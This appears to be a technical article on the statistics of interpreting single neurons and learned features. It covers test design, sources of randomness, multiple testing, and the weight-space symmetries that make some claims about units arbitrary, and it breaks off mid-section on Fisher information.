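# Statistical tests of claims about single neurons and learned features in neural networks

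## What is claimed about a neuron, and what a test of the claim needs

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights, which a training procedure sets by repeatedly reducing the network's errors on example data. Between input and output, the network computes many intermediate values. Interpretability researchers, who study the internal workings of trained networks, often assign a meaning to one of these values, such as that a neuron detects crosswalks or that a neuron detects snowy mountains. Whether the evidence supports such a label is a statistical question, and statisticians have well-tested tools for similar questions. Those tools are hard to apply to trained networks because many different settings of the weights compute exactly the same function, and because large networks contain many neurons that do nearly the same thing.

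### A small network

One intermediate layer is enough to show most of the difficulties:

$$y=\sum_{j=1}^{m} a_j\,\mathrm{relu}(w_j\cdot x)$$

Here $x$ is a list of $d$ numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. The network has $m$ neurons, also called units. Neuron $j$ multiplies $x$ entry by entry with a list of weights $w_j$, adds the products, and applies relu, which replaces a negative result with zero. The resulting number, $h_j(x)=\mathrm{relu}(w_j\cdot x)$, is the neuron's activation, and the $m$ activations together make up the layer. The weight $a_j$ sets how much neuron $j$ contributes to the output $y$. Real networks stack dozens of layers, but their units are similar. *Calibrated concept profiles* (Wilam, 2026) describes a neuron of a language model as a unit that receives a vector at one position of the text, applies its weight vector and a nonlinearity, and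 outputs one number.

With $d=100$ and $m=1{,}000$, this network has 101,000 weights. When trained on 10,000 examples, it is overparameterised, meaning it has far more weights than it needs to fit the data. Many weight settings therefore fit equally well, and the random starting point of training strongly affects which one results. The extra weights also leave room for redundancy. For example, replacing any unit with two copies whose output weights are $a_j/3$ and $2a_j/3$ leaves the network's output unchanged for every input.

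One unit often responds to several unrelated things, which makes any single label for it wrong much of the time. Researchers therefore also study learned features, in the hope that a direction cutting across many units will have one meaning where a unit has several. A direction is a list $v$ of $m$ numbers, and the feature's value on an input is $v\cdot h(x)$. (A single unit is the special case in which $v$ has one entry equal to 1 and zeros elsewhere.)

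A popular way to find such directions is the sparse autoencoder, a second model trained on the activations of the first. It learns to rebuild the layer as $h(x)\approx b+\sum_k z_k(x)\,v_k$, where $b$ is a constant, the number of directions $v_k$ is usually much larger than $m$, and only a few of the values $z_k(x)$, called latents, differ from zero on any one input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that a trained sparse autoencoder is evidence that a sparse set of directions rebuilds the activations well on the training data, but not that it is the only such set or that each direction matches a concept. Latents also come from a second training procedure with its own weights and random start, so they have every difficulty that units have and depend on additional choices.

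### Three claims that sound alike

"Unit 37 detects dogs" can mean at least three things.

The mildest claim is a response claim, for example that a unit's activation tends to be higher on pictures with dogs than on pictures without. Most published labels rest on this kind of evidence. *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) examined 64 units of an image classifier and gave them labels such as "pillow" and "ceiling fan". For 32 of them, at least 80 per cent of pictures of the labelled thing activated the unit, and 29 of the 32 also had significantly higher activations on those pictures than on others. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) describes a common criterion under which a unit represents a concept if its activation can successfully classify that concept. This is stricter because a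 unit can have a higher average activation on pictures with dogs and still classify them poorly.

An information claim compares the unit with its neighbours. It holds if the activation of unit 37 improves a prediction that already uses every other unit in the layer. *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) tests claims of this form in a network that predicts, from a DNA sequence, how accessible the DNA is in different cell types of the zebrafish embryo. For a group of units $C$ the hypothesis under test is

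$$Y \perp h_C \mid h_{\text{rest}}$$

which reads: once the activations of the rest of the layer are known, those in $C$ are independent of $Y$. $Y$ is the measured biological response here, so the test concerns what the units encode about the world. To find units that the network relies on, the same work replaces activations by relevance scores, which also reflect how later layers use each unit.

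A dependence claim is about how the output changes when someone intervenes on a unit. In an ablation, the experimenter sets the activation of unit 37 to zero, leaves everything else alone and recomputes the output. In the small network the output changes by exactly $-a_{37}h_{37}(x)$, so it depends on the unit whenever the unit is active and $a_{37}$ is not zero. No such formula is available for a deep network, so the experimenter has to run the altered network to measure the change.

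Even in the small network, one of these claims can be true of a unit while another is false. If $a_{37}=0$, unit 37 may respond to dogs perfectly, but the output does not depend on it. If units 37 and 38 are exact copies with non-zero output weights, both respond to dogs and the output depends on both, but neither carries any information that the other lacks. A unit can also carry information about dogs without responding to them. Suppose the activation of unit 5 is the brightness of the picture plus one if there is a dog, and that of unit 6 is the brightness alone. Unit 6 does not respond to dogs (assuming dogs are no brighter than anything else), but subtracting its activation from that of unit 5 gives one if there is a dog and zero otherwise, so unit 6 carries information about dogs that unit 5 lacks.

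Evidence for one claim therefore does not establish another. Joshi and colleagues illustrate this with refusal in language models. If activations in some layer predict whether the model will refuse a request, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) calls this error estimand/claim mismatch and lists it as one of four ways interpretability findings fail. The others are estimation error, cases where even the best explanation fits badly, and non-identifiability.

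### The parts of a test

Suppose someone checks the response claim by recording the activation of unit 37 on a sample of pictures. Even if the unit's activation is unrelated to dogs, its average on the dog pictures will differ a little by chance from its average on the rest. A test compares the observed difference with the differences that chance alone would produce.

The null hypothesis is that there is no effect, which here means that activations on dog pictures have the same distribution as activations on other pictures. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a difference at least as large as the one observed. People often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. The researcher rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value falls below a level fixed in advance, usually 0.05, which means accepting a 5 per cent risk of rejecting the null hypothesis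 when it is true. Power is the probability of rejecting the null hypothesis when it is false.

A test can have zero power if it uses too few images. The Mann–Whitney test, the usual choice in this literature, ranks all the activations together and checks whether the dog pictures rank higher. With three dog pictures and three others, there are 20 ways to arrange the ranks, all equally likely under the null hypothesis. The most favourable arrangement, with all three dogs on top, therefore has a p-value of 1/20, or exactly 0.05. *Understanding Contextual Bias in Agricultural CNNs Through Hidden-Neuron Concept Induction* (2026) applies this test whenever both groups contain at least three images, and requires a p-value strictly below 0.05. With three images in each group, an exact version of the test could never meet that requirement, however good the unit, so a failure to reject would be no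 evidence about the unit.

The same study also requires a minimum effect size, which measures how large the difference is rather than how certain it is that a difference exists. It uses Cliff's delta, which is the probability that a random picture with the concept activates the unit more strongly than a random picture without it, minus the probability of the reverse. The threshold is 0.33, so, ignoring ties, the picture with the concept has to activate the unit more strongly in about two comparisons out of three.

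Without such a requirement, a weak unit can pass. *Do CNNs Internally Represent Real and Fake Images Differently?* (2026) reports a p-value of 0.006 for a unit labelled "car". Every car picture activated it, but so did 66 per cent of the other pictures, and its average activation was 1.86 for car pictures and 1.37 for the others. For a unit labelled "bidet", the corresponding averages were 3.10 and 0.66. Both differences are statistically significant, but only the bidet unit looks much like a detector. Comparing raw averages across units is risky, because a gap of 0.5 is large for a unit whose activation varies by tenths and negligible for one that varies by tens. Wilam addresses this by dividing the difference by the unit's own spread on ordinary input.

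P-values for a unit and a concept can come from tests of different null hypotheses. *In Search of Grandmother Cells* (2026) uses the null hypothesis that no unit is preferentially associated with any concept, and treats the association scores of different units as independent draws from one distribution. Rejecting this hypothesis means that a unit stands out from the other units, which is a different finding from the unit having a higher activation on dogs, for example. Redundant units would violate the independence assumption.

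Joshi and colleagues define an estimand as the quantity that would answer the question if someone could compute it exactly. For the response claim, the estimand might be unit 37's average activation over all dog pictures minus its average over all other pictures. An estimand is identifiable if an unlimited number of observations of the kind available would determine its value.

More data reduces sampling error, but it does not help when the data cannot determine the quantity being estimated. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* gives an example. Two units, $A$ and $B$, each copy an input $X$ that is 0 or 1, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. The output always equals $X$, whether both units are kept or one of them is set to zero. Comparing outputs in this way therefore cannot show whether $A$, $B$ or both produce the behaviour, however many inputs are tried. Preferring the smallest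 explanation still leaves a tie between $A$ and $B$. Forcing each unit in turn to 1 while $X$ is 0 does separate the three explanations. The output becomes 1 in both experiments, and only the explanation containing both units predicts this each time.

### Where the chance comes from

In a textbook regression, the coefficients are unknown, and the standard error of a coefficient describes how far the estimate would move if someone collected new data. In a trained network, by contrast, the weights are known exactly, and together with the input they determine every activation. Asiaee (2026) makes this point in *Certified Interventional Fidelity* with a small network much like the one above. There is "no extra randomness inside the network", and its internal values become random only when someone samples the inputs or the interventions.

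So the probability in a p-value has to come from somewhere outside the finished network. The candidates are the inputs on which the researcher examines it, the data on which someone trained it, and the random seed, which sets the starting weights and the order of the training examples. Write $\theta$ for all the weights of a network and

$$\Delta_{37}(\theta)=\mathbb{E}[h_{37}(x)\mid \text{dog}]-\mathbb{E}[h_{37}(x)\mid \text{no dog}]$$

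for the difference in average activation. "Unit 37 detects dogs" then has a different null hypothesis for each source of chance:

| What varies | What stays fixed | Null hypothesis | One observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The finished network | $\Delta_{37}=0$ in this network | One picture |
| Training data | Architecture and seed | $\Delta_{37}$ averages 0 over networks trained on fresh datasets | One dataset and the network trained on it |
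| Random seed | Architecture and training data | $\Delta_{37}$ averages 0 over training runs | One training run |

Inputs are easy to sample, and ten thousand pictures give ten thousand observations. But the conclusion holds only for the network tested and the kind of picture sampled. As Wilam stresses, the researcher chooses that kind. For example, a unit that separates dogs from furniture may fail to separate dogs from wolves. Researchers who write prompts by hand fix every circumstance without saying so. With passages collected from real text, no circumstance is held fixed, so nobody can describe the population they represent.

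Dependence claims also need a population of inputs. In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) computed the effects of interventions on the internal connections of GPT-2 small, an early language model, on a task that required naming the right person in a sentence. The effect for a single input has no sampling error, but it varied widely from one input to the next. A statement about how much a component matters in general therefore refers to an average over some distribution of inputs.

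The training-data row is the closest to classical statistics and the hardest to sample, because each observation requires a new dataset and a new network. Classical formulas can replace this repetition, but only under conditions that redundant units tend to violate.

One well-known collection of models for studying the effect of the random seed comes from Sellam, Yadlowsky and colleagues (2021). *The MultiBERTs* distinguishes conclusions about an artifact, meaning one particular trained model, from conclusions about the procedure that produced it. The team trained the language model BERT 25 times with different starting weights and a different order of the training text, and each run took about four and a half days on 16 specialised chips. The text itself was the same each time, so the collection cannot show the effect of using other training data. Their statistical method, the Multi-Bootstrap,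 resamples the runs and the test examples separately, so that a large test set does not make conclusions about the procedure look more certain than they are.

Across seeds the sentence itself runs into trouble, because the numbering of units is arbitrary. If the starting weights treat all units alike, unit 37 has the same prospects as unit 12, and a hypothesis about the average of "unit 37" over runs is not about anything in particular. A sensible replacement is: a training run produces at least one unit whose $\Delta$ exceeds a stated threshold. The estimand is then the share of runs for which this is true. If all of 25 runs contain such a unit, the data support, with 95 per cent confidence, a share of at least 89 per cent. If a researcher has one run and finds the unit there, the same calculation supports a share of at least 5 per cent, and a million further pictures of dogs will not raise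 it. (Networks with random weights, which some tests use as a baseline, are a different population again.)

### Thousands of units at once

All of this concerns a single unit, such as unit 37, but someone has usually looked through a whole layer before choosing it. If none of a layer's 4,096 units had anything to do with dogs, testing each at the 0.05 level would still falsely identify about 205 dog detectors on average.

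In *High-Dimensional Statistics* (Maleki, Sen and colleagues, 2026), twelve statisticians review progress and open problems in their field. They list methods for testing many hypotheses while screening thousands of neurons among the things that statisticians "can develop". They also write that many current findings about the insides of networks rest on small sets of examples or on qualitative judgement, which creates an obvious risk of cherry-picking, and that there is no consensus on how to assess whether an interpretation is complete, minimal or general. Some such methods have appeared since. For example, the zebrafish study, from October 2026, limits the risk of any false rejection across a whole tree of unit groups within a layer.

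The review also explains why older methods can't be applied unchanged to problems with very many variables. Techniques that keep a large model stable bias its estimates, simple estimators no longer follow the normal distribution that textbook tests rely on, and choosing variables by looking at the data invalidates any test that ignores the choice. The first two problems affect quantities estimated from training data, so a researcher who only samples inputs to a finished network can mostly avoid them. The third can affect any study. If a researcher selects a unit for its strong activations on a set of dog pictures and then tests it on the same pictures, the p-value will be too small even if the rest of the analysis is correct. Testing the unit on new pictures removes this error.

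## Which statements about a unit survive relabelling and rescaling

A sound test on new pictures can still measure something arbitrary. A symmetry is a change to the weights that leaves the output the same for every input, and an equivalence class is the set of all weight settings that compute the same function. A statement that is true of one network in the class and false of another is not about the function. It may be a good statement about one particular network, but knowing that network's output for every input would not be enough to tell whether it is true.

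### Changes that leave the output alone

Swapping units 12 and 37 in the small network, each with its incoming weights $w$ and outgoing weight $a$, leaves the output unchanged because it only reorders the terms of a sum. The same holds for all 1,000! orderings of a layer of 1,000 units. A unit's index therefore identifies it only within its own network.

Rescaling works because $\mathrm{relu}(cz)=c\,\mathrm{relu}(z)$ for any positive $c$. For example,

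$$2\,\mathrm{relu}(3x_1-x_2)=0.5\,\mathrm{relu}(12x_1-4x_2)$$

for every input. At $x_1=x_2=1$ the activation is 2 in the left-hand version and 8 in the right-hand one, and the unit adds 4 to the output in both. The incoming weights have length 3.2 on the left and 12.6 on the right. If another unit in the layer has incoming weights of length 5, a ranking by weight size puts that unit above this one in the left-hand version and below it in the right-hand one. (Multiplying the length by the outgoing weight repairs this, since the product is 6.3 in both.) In a deep network, as Bona-Pellissier, Malgouyres and Bachoc (2022), in *Local Identifiability of Deep ReLU Neural Networks*, set out, every hidden unit has its own positive factor, which multiplies its incoming weights and bias and divides its outgoing weights.

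Rescaling a unit doesn't change the result of most tests of response claims. The Mann–Whitney test and Cliff's delta use only the order of the activations, and Wilam's division by a unit's own spread cancels the factor. Rescaling does change the size of a raw difference in averages, though not its sign. If the claim is that a training run produces at least one unit whose $\Delta$ exceeds a threshold, the threshold should be in multiples of the unit's own spread, because multiplying a weak unit's incoming weights by a hundred could otherwise raise its $\Delta$ above almost any threshold. Rescaling also changes the effect of setting an activation to a fixed nonzero value. Setting it to 5 raises the output by 6 on the left and lowers it by 1.5 on the right, whereas setting it to zero lowers the output by 4 in both versions.

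Some networks use tanh, which maps any number to a value between −1 and 1, instead of relu. Because $\tanh(-z)=-\tanh(z)$, reversing the signs of a unit's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights leaves the network's output unchanged. A layer of $q$ units has $2^q$ choices of sign and $q!$ orderings, so it has $2^q\cdot q!$ equivalent versions, or about 3.7 billion for $q=10$. Reversing a unit's signs turns high activations on dogs into low ones and a Cliff's delta of 0.6 into −0.6. The unit still separates dogs from the rest, but it is no longer true that its activations are high on dogs.

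Splitting a unit into copies is more troublesome, because one copy's share of the outgoing weight can be negative. An outgoing weight of 2 can be split into $a$ and $2-a$ for any $a$, such as 0.7 and 1.3, or 102 and −100. Only the total is fixed, so ablating the first copy could change the output by 0.7 times the activation or by 102 times the activation. In the second case, the other copy appears to counteract the first. *Expand-and-Cluster* (Martinelli, Şimşek et al., 2024) also describes groups of copies whose outgoing weights sum to zero. With weights 5 and −5, ablating either copy alone changes the output, but ablating both does not.

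Finally, if a unit's outgoing weight is zero, changing its incoming weights does not affect the network's outputs, so we cannot learn from the outputs what the unit responds to.

The table follows one unit through four of these changes. For a split, it follows one of the two copies.

| Quantity | Swapping two units | Positive rescaling (ReLU) | Sign flip (tanh) | Splitting into copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
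| Index in the layer | changes | same | same | same |
| Size of incoming weights | same | changes | same | same |
| Outgoing weight | same | changes | changes sign | changes |
| Raw activation | same | changes | changes sign | same |
| Rank order of inputs by activation | same | same | reverses | same |
| Contribution to the output, $a_jh_j(x)$ | same | same | same | changes |
| Total contribution of a unit and its copies | same | same | same | same |

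### Sussmann's theorem, and why surplus units fall outside it

In 1992 Héctor Sussmann proved that, for a tanh network with one hidden layer and no redundancy, permutations and sign flips are the only symmetries. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, restates the theorem for

$$f(x)=d+\sum_{i=1}^{q}a_i\tanh(b_ix+c_i)$$

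with a single input $x$, though the result extends to many inputs. Here $c_i$ is a constant, or bias, that the unit adds before applying tanh, and $d$ is a constant added to the output. A weight setting is irreducible if it meets four conditions:

- no outgoing weight $a_i$ is zero;
- no incoming weight $b_i$ is zero (such a unit would have the same activation on every input);
- no two units have the same pair $(b_i,c_i)$;
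- no unit's pair is exactly minus another's.

Two irreducible settings compute the same function if and only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other. The 3.7 billion versions of an irreducible ten-unit layer are therefore the only ten-unit settings that compute its function, and they all contain the same ten units up to sign.

Sussmann also showed that a parameter setting breaks one of the four conditions exactly when some network with fewer units computes the same function. For example, if a layer has ten units but eight would be enough, at least one unit is silent or constant, or matches another up to sign. In each case, some parameters can vary continuously without changing the function.

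Farrugia-Roberts worked out the shape of the equivalence class in that case. The versions of a reducible network form one connected set, whereas those of an irreducible network are isolated points. If half the units would be enough to compute the same function, a path of at most seven straight segments joins any two versions. A role can move from unit $i$ to a blank unit $k$, whose weights are all zero, in three steps. First, we slide unit $k$'s incoming weight and bias to match those of unit $i$, which has no effect on the output because unit $k$'s outgoing weight is still zero. Then we gradually move the outgoing weight from $i$ to $k$, keeping the sum constant. Finally, we slide unit $i$'s incoming weight and bias to zero. The output never changes, but unit $k$ has taken over the role of unit $i$, which no longer responds to anything.

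One can object that reducible settings have zero volume, so that weights drawn at random would essentially never be reducible. Farrugia-Roberts replies that training does not draw weights at random, and that reducible solutions may be attractive to it because they are simple. It also seems unlikely that exact reducibility is what matters in practice. Two trained units that are nearly copies satisfy Sussmann's conditions, so their weights are formally unique, but the output may differ so little between very different settings that no realistic dataset could tell them apart. (The likelihood is singular at the exact duplicate, which also undermines classical standard errors nearby.)

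Even in a network with surplus units, some properties of units are not arbitrary. Martinelli and colleagues trained oversized "student" networks to imitate a smaller target network. They show that if a student imitates the target perfectly, every hidden unit of the target must appear in the student at least once, with the same incoming weights up to sign or scale. They used this to recover targets from their outputs. They pooled the incoming weights of several students and kept the clusters that recurred, which gave less than 10 per cent too many units. So "this function needs a unit with these incoming weights, up to sign or scale" can be a claim about the function. But this depends on the target having no surplus units and the students matching it exactly, and two ordinary training runs on the same photographs do not compute the same function.

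### Further freedom in ReLU networks

"Up to sign" is a bigger loss for relu than for tanh, because $\mathrm{relu}(-z)$ is not just $\mathrm{relu}(z)$ with the sign changed. It is zero wherever the original was positive. A single ReLU unit cannot flip on its own, but several can do so together, since $\mathrm{relu}(z)-\mathrm{relu}(-z)=z$. For example,

$$\mathrm{relu}(x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(-x_1-x_2)=\mathrm{relu}(-x_1)+\mathrm{relu}(-x_2)+\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2).$$

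Every unit on the right is active on exactly the inputs where its counterpart on the left is inactive (ignoring the boundary). No unit is surplus, because the function has three creases and each unit can supply only one. This example works only because the three linear terms cancel, which would not happen with random weights. Surplus units remove the need for this cancellation. Flipping any set of units in the small network changes the output by some linear function $L\cdot x$, and two surplus units can restore it, as $\mathrm{relu}(L\cdot x)-\mathrm{relu}(-L\cdot x)$. A network with two surplus units therefore has an exact equivalent in which all its other units respond to the opposite inputs.

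Deep ReLU networks have symmetries that involve several layers at once. In tanh networks every symmetry acts within a single layer, according to Zhang and Bölcskei (2026), in *Complete Identification of Deep ReLU Networks through Łukasiewicz Logic*. For ReLU they give the example

$$\mathrm{relu}(1-\mathrm{relu}(1-x))=\mathrm{relu}(x)-\mathrm{relu}(x-1).$$

Both sides are 0 for $x$ below 0, equal to $x$ between 0 and 1, and 1 above that. On the left, a unit in the second hidden layer levels off in this way, while on the right the only hidden layer has two units whose activations grow without limit. So the function alone does not determine whether any unit levels off. If $x$ stays between 0 and 1, the inner relu on the left leaves its input unchanged, so Zhang and Bölcskei call the symmetry "pseudo-deep". Their main theorem covers all the symmetries. Barring degenerate cases, two ReLU networks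 agree on all inputs between 0 and 1 if and only if one can be turned into the other in finitely many steps of algebra, using the axioms of a logic with truth values between 0 and 1.

Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, call any symmetry other than permutation and positive scaling a "hidden symmetry", and list four ways one can arise. A unit in a later layer may never become active, for example because its weights and bias are all negative and its inputs, which are relu outputs, cannot be negative. Two units in adjacent layers may never be active on the same input. A later relu may output zero throughout the region where some earlier weights make a difference. Or the activations of one layer may lie in a lower-dimensional flat subset of the space, so that some changes to the next layer's weights have no effect.

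The case of two units that are never active together is easy to write down:

$$\mathrm{relu}\big(\mathrm{relu}(-x)-w\,\mathrm{relu}(x)\big)=\mathrm{relu}(-x)\quad\text{for every } w\ge 0.$$

In the network with $w=50$, ablating the unit $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ does not change the later unit's activation on any input. Someone who read only the weights might wrongly report that $\mathrm{relu}(x)$ strongly inhibits the later unit. Claims about the units' responses remain correct in this example because all the activations are the same for every $w$.

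To see how common such freedom is, Grigsby and colleagues drew 5,000 random initialisations for each of several architectures. They counted the networks in which small weight changes can alter the function in as many independent ways as the architecture allows, which suggests that a network has no hidden symmetries. With the input and all hidden layers 5, 10 or 15 units wide, the shares were 25, 48 and 66 per cent for three hidden layers, but fell sharply to 1, 3 and 5 per cent for five. When they kept the input at 5 numbers and widened only the hidden layers, the share fell slightly. These networks were tiny and untrained, so the percentages are weak evidence about modern models.

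Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, show that whenever the input and every hidden layer are at least two wide, some region of weight settings has no symmetries beyond permutation and positive scaling. The same architecture can have another region where no unit is removable, yet the weights can still vary continuously in other ways without changing the network's function. Removing surplus units is therefore not enough to make the weights of a deep ReLU network unique, although it is enough for one layer of tanh units.

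Part of this extra freedom exists only because one layer feeds another. Gegenfurtner, Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *The Symmetries of Three-Layer ReLU Networks*, show that a later layer can hide the point at which an earlier unit switches on. The smallest case has one unit in each of two hidden layers:

$$\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x+1)-2)=\mathrm{relu}(\mathrm{relu}(x-1))=\mathrm{relu}(x-1).$$

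If $x$ measures how dog-like a picture is, the first-layer unit is active on every picture with $x$ above −1 in one network and only on clear dogs, with $x$ above 1, in the other. The later unit's output is the same in both networks. Even the rank order of inputs by first-layer activation is not fully invariant here, because pictures between −1 and 1 have distinct activations in one network and are all tied at zero in the other.

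Gegenfurtner and colleagues found exactly when networks with two hidden layers have hidden symmetries, provided the first hidden layer is no wider than the input and the weights are free of coincidences. Whether a hidden symmetry exists depends only on the signs of the weights and biases in the second hidden layer. One exists if some unit there has only negative weights and biases (it is never active), if some unit has only positive ones (it is always active), or if all the units have a positive weight from the same earlier unit and all their other weights and biases are negative. When every layer has 5 units and the weights are drawn at random, they bound the share of networks without hidden symmetries between 84 and 92 per cent. The third case has a probability below one in a million, so it accounts for almost none of the rest. Trained weights do not have random signs, so this range may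 not apply to trained networks. They also prove that checking adjacent layers is not enough, because in some networks each pair of consecutive layers is identifiable (up to permutation and scaling) but three layers in a row are not.

### Why individual units are candidates for a meaning at all

Suppose the small network had no relu, so that the hidden layer was $Z=uX$ and the output was $Y=vZ$ for two matrices $u$ and $v$. For any invertible matrix $r$, replacing $u$ with $ru$ and $v$ with $vr^{-1}$ leaves the output unchanged, because $r^{-1}r$ cancels. This includes every rotation of the hidden layer. Any direction in that layer can therefore become coordinate 37, so there is no reason to prefer the original coordinates. Statisticians call this the rotation problem in factor analysis.

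An elementwise nonlinearity, which acts on each coordinate separately, removes most of that freedom. Suppose two units compute 1 and −1 before relu, which turns them into $(1,0)$. If we first rotate $(1,-1)$ by 45 degrees, we get $(\sqrt2,0)$, which relu leaves unchanged, and rotating back gives $(1,-1)$. The results differ because relu sets negative coordinates to zero, and the rotated vector has none. The only invertible matrices that give the same result whether applied before or after relu are permutations combined with positive rescalings. For tanh they are permutations combined with sign flips.

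The unit axes are therefore privileged, meaning that the network's computation treats them differently from other directions. This makes "unit 37" better defined than "coordinate 37 of a linear stage", but it does not show that unit 37 means anything. Researchers test whether meanings line up with the axes by rotating the activations and examining them again.

Units inside a ReLU network can also lose their privileged status. A unit that is active on every input acts linearly, and a group of such units can be mixed much like the coordinates of a linear stage. Gegenfurtner and colleagues calculate that, in the simplest case, a group of $p$ such units has $p^2$ dimensions of freedom, or 100 for ten units, provided the units stay active. This is a reason to check how often a unit is inactive before labelling it.

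Rescaling a single unit can change the features that a sparse autoencoder learns. The autoencoder usually learns by minimising the squared error with which it rebuilds the raw activations. Multiplying one unit's activation by 100 and dividing its outgoing weights by 100 leaves the network's function and the unit's rank order of inputs unchanged. But errors in rebuilding that unit now count 10,000 times as much, so the autoencoder will probably learn different directions. Dividing each unit's activation by its spread before training the autoencoder would remove this dependence on scale.

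### Is a meaningful unit just luck?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi (2023), in *Symmetries of Neural Networks*, uses the symmetries to argue against interpreting single units. A network's function does not determine its weights, and if something like the rotation problem applies, then for any network where unit 37 represents the face of a grandmother, Nonna Anna, there are completely equivalent networks in which no single unit does. Getting the feature in such a simple form is then luck, or in his phrase "luck-of-the-optimizer-initialization". He takes this as a good reason not to read specific units as representing specific features, even if inputs with those features activate them strongly. (He calls the existence of a continuous freedom in nonlinear networks a hunch, and notes that a 2022 paper by Godfrey and colleagues draws a conclusion about interpretation that sounds backwards to him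 and that he needs to think about further.)

The weak point in Shalizi's argument is the claim that equivalent networks without an Anna unit exist. Permutations, rescalings and sign flips cannot produce one, because they only change the Anna unit's position, scale or sign. For an irreducible tanh layer, Sussmann's theorem rules out any other transformation, so every equivalent network of the same size has an Anna unit, up to sign. A ReLU network with one hidden layer is similar, barring coincidences in the weights. But Shalizi's claim does hold for linear stages, for units that contribute nothing to the output, and for ReLU layers with a couple of spare units, where the Anna unit can become one that is inactive on Anna and active on everyone else. Large networks are deep and have many spare units, so the argument is stronger for them than the one-layer theorems suggest.

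Response and dependence claims about a trained network describe the units in that network, so they are true or false whatever equivalent networks look like. Shalizi's wording allows for this: he grants that unit 37 may well represent Anna "in this neural net". If ablating unit 37 stops this network from recognising Anna, someone who wants to edit or monitor the network can use that fact, even if ablating unit 37 in an equivalent network would do nothing.

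Shalizi's argument does apply to claims about more than the one network. "Recognising Anna requires a dedicated unit" is a claim about the function, so it must hold for every network in the equivalence class. "Networks trained on these photographs develop an Anna unit" is a claim about training runs, and a single run that produces such a unit is weak evidence for it. Rescaling or flipping tanh units preserves the information in every activation, but splitting unit 37 into two copies can make a claim about the information in that unit false.

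### Symmetries that hold only on the data

The symmetries so far preserve the output on all inputs, or at least on a whole range of them. A network only receives some inputs, and many more changes preserve its output on those. Suppose pixels 1 and 2 have the same brightness in every photograph. Then $\mathrm{relu}(3x_1-x_2)$ and $\mathrm{relu}(x_1+x_2)$ have the same activation on every photograph, although one set of weights suggests a contrast between the pixels and the other a sum. A response claim that rests on those photographs is therefore equally true of both units, but a claim based on the weights is not. On an image where the two pixels differ, the units have different activations.

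Bürgin, Herbst and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Structural Symmetries*, study how such approximate symmetries affect which unit learns which feature. In an ordinary layer the units are interchangeable, so the random starting weights decide which unit ends up with which feature. Designers can break the symmetry by adding fixed random weights to the trainable ones and using the same fixed weights in every run. Bürgin and colleagues show that this need not give each unit its own identity, because on data that vary in only a few directions, all the units may still be able to compute the same functions. The units differ in the smallest size of trainable weights they need to compute a given function on the data. Training tends to favour small weights, so units are unlikely to swap features if the swap requires large weights.

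In the simplest version of their setting, when the fixed weights are much larger than the trainable ones, swapping the functions of units $i$ and $j$ raises the total squared size of the trainable weights by roughly

$$2\,\lVert v_i-v_j\rVert^2$$

where $v_i$ is the part of unit $i$'s fixed weights that lies along directions in which the data vary. Fixed weights in other directions have no effect. For $m$ units and data that vary in $k$ directions, their lower bound on the smallest gap between any two units contains the factor $m^{-2/k}$. With 1,000 units this factor is 0.87 if the data vary in 100 directions, but one in a million if they vary in only one, and then many pairs of units are practically interchangeable despite the fixed weights. Making the fixed weights larger helps, but it also restricts what the layer can learn, so stable identities have a price.

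Bürgin and colleagues assume that a layer often learns essentially the same set of features in every run, and that runs differ mainly in which unit has which feature. If this is right, the luck that Shalizi describes mostly affects the Anna unit's number, 37, and other runs would also have an Anna unit somewhere in the layer. Checking this requires a way to match units between runs.

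## Why classical tests fail on a redundant hidden unit

Statisticians were testing hypotheses about small neural networks long before anyone tried to label neurons. They treated the network as a regression model fitted to noisy data and its weights as estimates of unknown quantities. A natural hypothesis to test is that hidden unit $k$ is unnecessary. To test whether an ordinary regression coefficient is zero, software computes a standard error and a p-value. The same calculation produces a p-value for a hidden unit, but that p-value can be badly wrong if the unit really is unnecessary.

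The usual model in this literature is

$$y=f_\theta(x)+\varepsilon,\qquad f_\theta(x)=\beta+\sum_{j=1}^{m}a_j\tanh(w_j\cdot x+b_j)$$

where $\varepsilon$ is noise with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, $\beta$ and the $b_j$ are biases, and $\theta$ stands for all the weights and biases together. Let $f_0$ be the true function, which some setting of $\theta$ computes exactly.

### A hypothesis made of several pieces

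Unit $k$ is unnecessary if the network can compute $f_0$ while unit $k$ breaks one of Sussmann's conditions. Each way of breaking them leaves some parameters undetermined:

- $a_k=0$, while $w_k$ and $b_k$ can be anything;
- $w_k=0$, so the unit is constant, and the data determine only the total $\beta+a_k\tanh(b_k)$;
- $w_k$ and $b_k$ equal the weights and bias of another unit $j$, and the data determine only the sum $a_j+a_k$ (or the difference, if they are equal with opposite signs).

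The null hypothesis is the union of these sets. A textbook null hypothesis fixes a definite number of parameters, and that number, the degrees of freedom, determines which chi-square distribution to use. With 100 inputs, however, the sets fix 1, 100 and 101 parameters respectively.

The data also depend on the weights only through $f_0$. "Unit 3 is unnecessary" and "unit 7 is unnecessary" both mean that $m-1$ units are enough to compute $f_0$, so they are the same hypothesis about how the data were generated. At best, we can use a test to learn how many units the function needs, but not which fitted unit is surplus.

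The smallest example is a network with one input, one hidden unit and no biases, $f(x)=a\tanh(wx)$, where the true function is $f_0=0$. The network computes zero whenever $a=0$ or $w=0$, so the null hypothesis corresponds to the two axes of the $(a,w)$ plane, which cross at the origin.

### Why the Fisher information is singular

The Fisher information matrix measures how precisely the data determine each combination of parameters. For Gaussian noise, the information from one observation is

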